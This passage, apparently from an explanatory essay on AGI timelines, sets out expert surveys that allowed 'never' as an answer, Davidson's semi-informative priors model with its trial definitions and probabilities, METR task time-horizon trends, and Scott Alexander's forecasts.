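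A few surveys have let people answer "never". One, run by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, asked for the years by which the chance of human-level machine intelligence would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Of 170 respondents, two ticked "never" for 10 per cent, seven for 50 per cent and 28 for 90 per cent. Those 28, about one in six, evidently thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such intelligence would never arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 per cent of the people invited took part, and that most respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. People who think the question is misguided may not have replied.

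Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only four respondents (3.9 per cent) said that AGI can't be achieved, while 22.3 per cent said that it already exists. The 3.9 per cent is the share of respondents who ruled AGI out, not the probability that it will never be built, because the other 99 may each have had some doubt. A respondent could also think AGI is achievable and still expect that nobody will ever build it.

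### Counting years of failure

In 2021 Davidson published a forecast for what is now Coefficient Giving that deliberately ignores most of what people know about AI. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Since then this person has learned only what resources went into AI research each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

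Laplace's rule would give 20 per cent. But it also implies that the Dartmouth researchers should have expected a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and 91 per cent in their first ten. Davidson replaces the 50 per cent with a *first-trial probability*, a judgement about how likely the first attempt was to succeed. If this is 1/*X*, then in the version he prefers, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is

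1/(*X* + *n*).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *X* is 2. Multiplying the chances of failure shows that the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Davidson chose *X* by looking at other ambitious technologies that scientists have seriously tried to build, at inventions that transformed work, and at how long mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures. With one trial per year, he favours a first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At 1 in 300, after 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4 per cent.

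A trial doesn't have to be a year. Davidson also tries counting each 1 per cent increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI, or each 1 per cent increase in the computing used for the largest AI system. He expected both to grow quickly, which packs more trials into the years before 2036 and raises the forecast:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
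|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He combined the three definitions, gave an initial weight of 10 per cent to AGI being impossible, and reached an overall estimate of an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. He found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible for 2036.

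If AGI is possible and time is counted in calendar years, the model makes eventual success certain whatever the first-trial probability, because the hazards add up to infinity. But the timing depends on that probability. The chance of success reaches 50 per cent by 2183 if the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, by 2383 if it is 1 in 300, and by 3083 if it is 1 in 1,000.

Past failures to build AGI are only weak evidence about whether it is possible. Someone who began with a 10 per cent probability that AGI is impossible, and gave the first trial a 1 in 300 chance of success, should have raised that 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent by 2020. Davidson concludes that people who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 per cent must be relying mostly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

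Since then, the calendar-year version's central figure has fallen from about 4 to 3 per cent, because five more years have passed without AGI and five fewer remain before 2036. Measured in computing, the change is much greater. The largest training run grew from about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025, or some 740 increases of 1 per cent. The model counts each increase as a failure, and nothing that AI systems learned to do in those years can raise its forecast.

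Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists as one of the model's weaknesses that it doesn't account for progress in AI. It says the model's near-term predictions are too high because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The same omission could now make them too low. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, and there is far more of that evidence now than in 2021.

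### Fast and slow readings of the trends

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI systems could eventually improve themselves recursively, but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

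Many forecasts of early arrival rely on a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long software tasks take human experts, then estimates the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, called the system's *time horizon*. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose horizon was already 3 hours and 6 minutes.

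The survey's respondents also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings, so the experts' median implies one doubling every year and a half to two years. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80 per cent horizon had been doubling about every 4.2 months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts were either expecting a sharp slowdown or not extrapolating the trend.

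In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes the trend more literally. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He thinks AI systems are already clever enough in one sense, but still get confused, invent facts and struggle to act independently. He takes METR's measure and others like it as signs that these weaknesses are shrinking exponentially.

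Alexander's forecast could be too late if AI speeds up AI research, though he says nobody knows whether that process would take off or stall for lack of computing power. It could be too early if progress is harder near the top of the human range, where there is less data, or if AI systems need a better kind of memory. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. He gives an even chance that such AI would take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90 per cent of these jobs to actually doing half of them.

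The hardest step in any of these forecasts is getting from software tasks to other work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030, but their answers put AGI at around 2057. Alexander's forecast leaves much less time between the two. Faster doubling in the length of software tasks AI can complete would not settle which forecast is right, because the disagreement is about how well success on those tasks predicts success in other work. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters because people disagreed so much about what measurements of AI's research ability imply.

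The measurements also have limits. METR (May 2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. Steady averages can also hide sudden changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where AI models improved abruptly once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are, so a smooth trend may not show when a crucial ability will appear.

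Short-range forecasts of AI have been fairly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI also found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. The forecasters in the AI Futures Project's survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Their accuracy over one year is some evidence that they understand the trends, but it doesn't test their assumption about where the trends lead. As Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody yet has a set of resolved forecasts to check predictions of AGI against.

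Alexander leaves a 25 per cent chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or not at all. He attributes it partly to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and he doesn't say how much of it is the chance that AGI never arrives. If someone proved that AGI will arrive eventually, he would have to move that part to some later date, but the proof wouldn't show which one.
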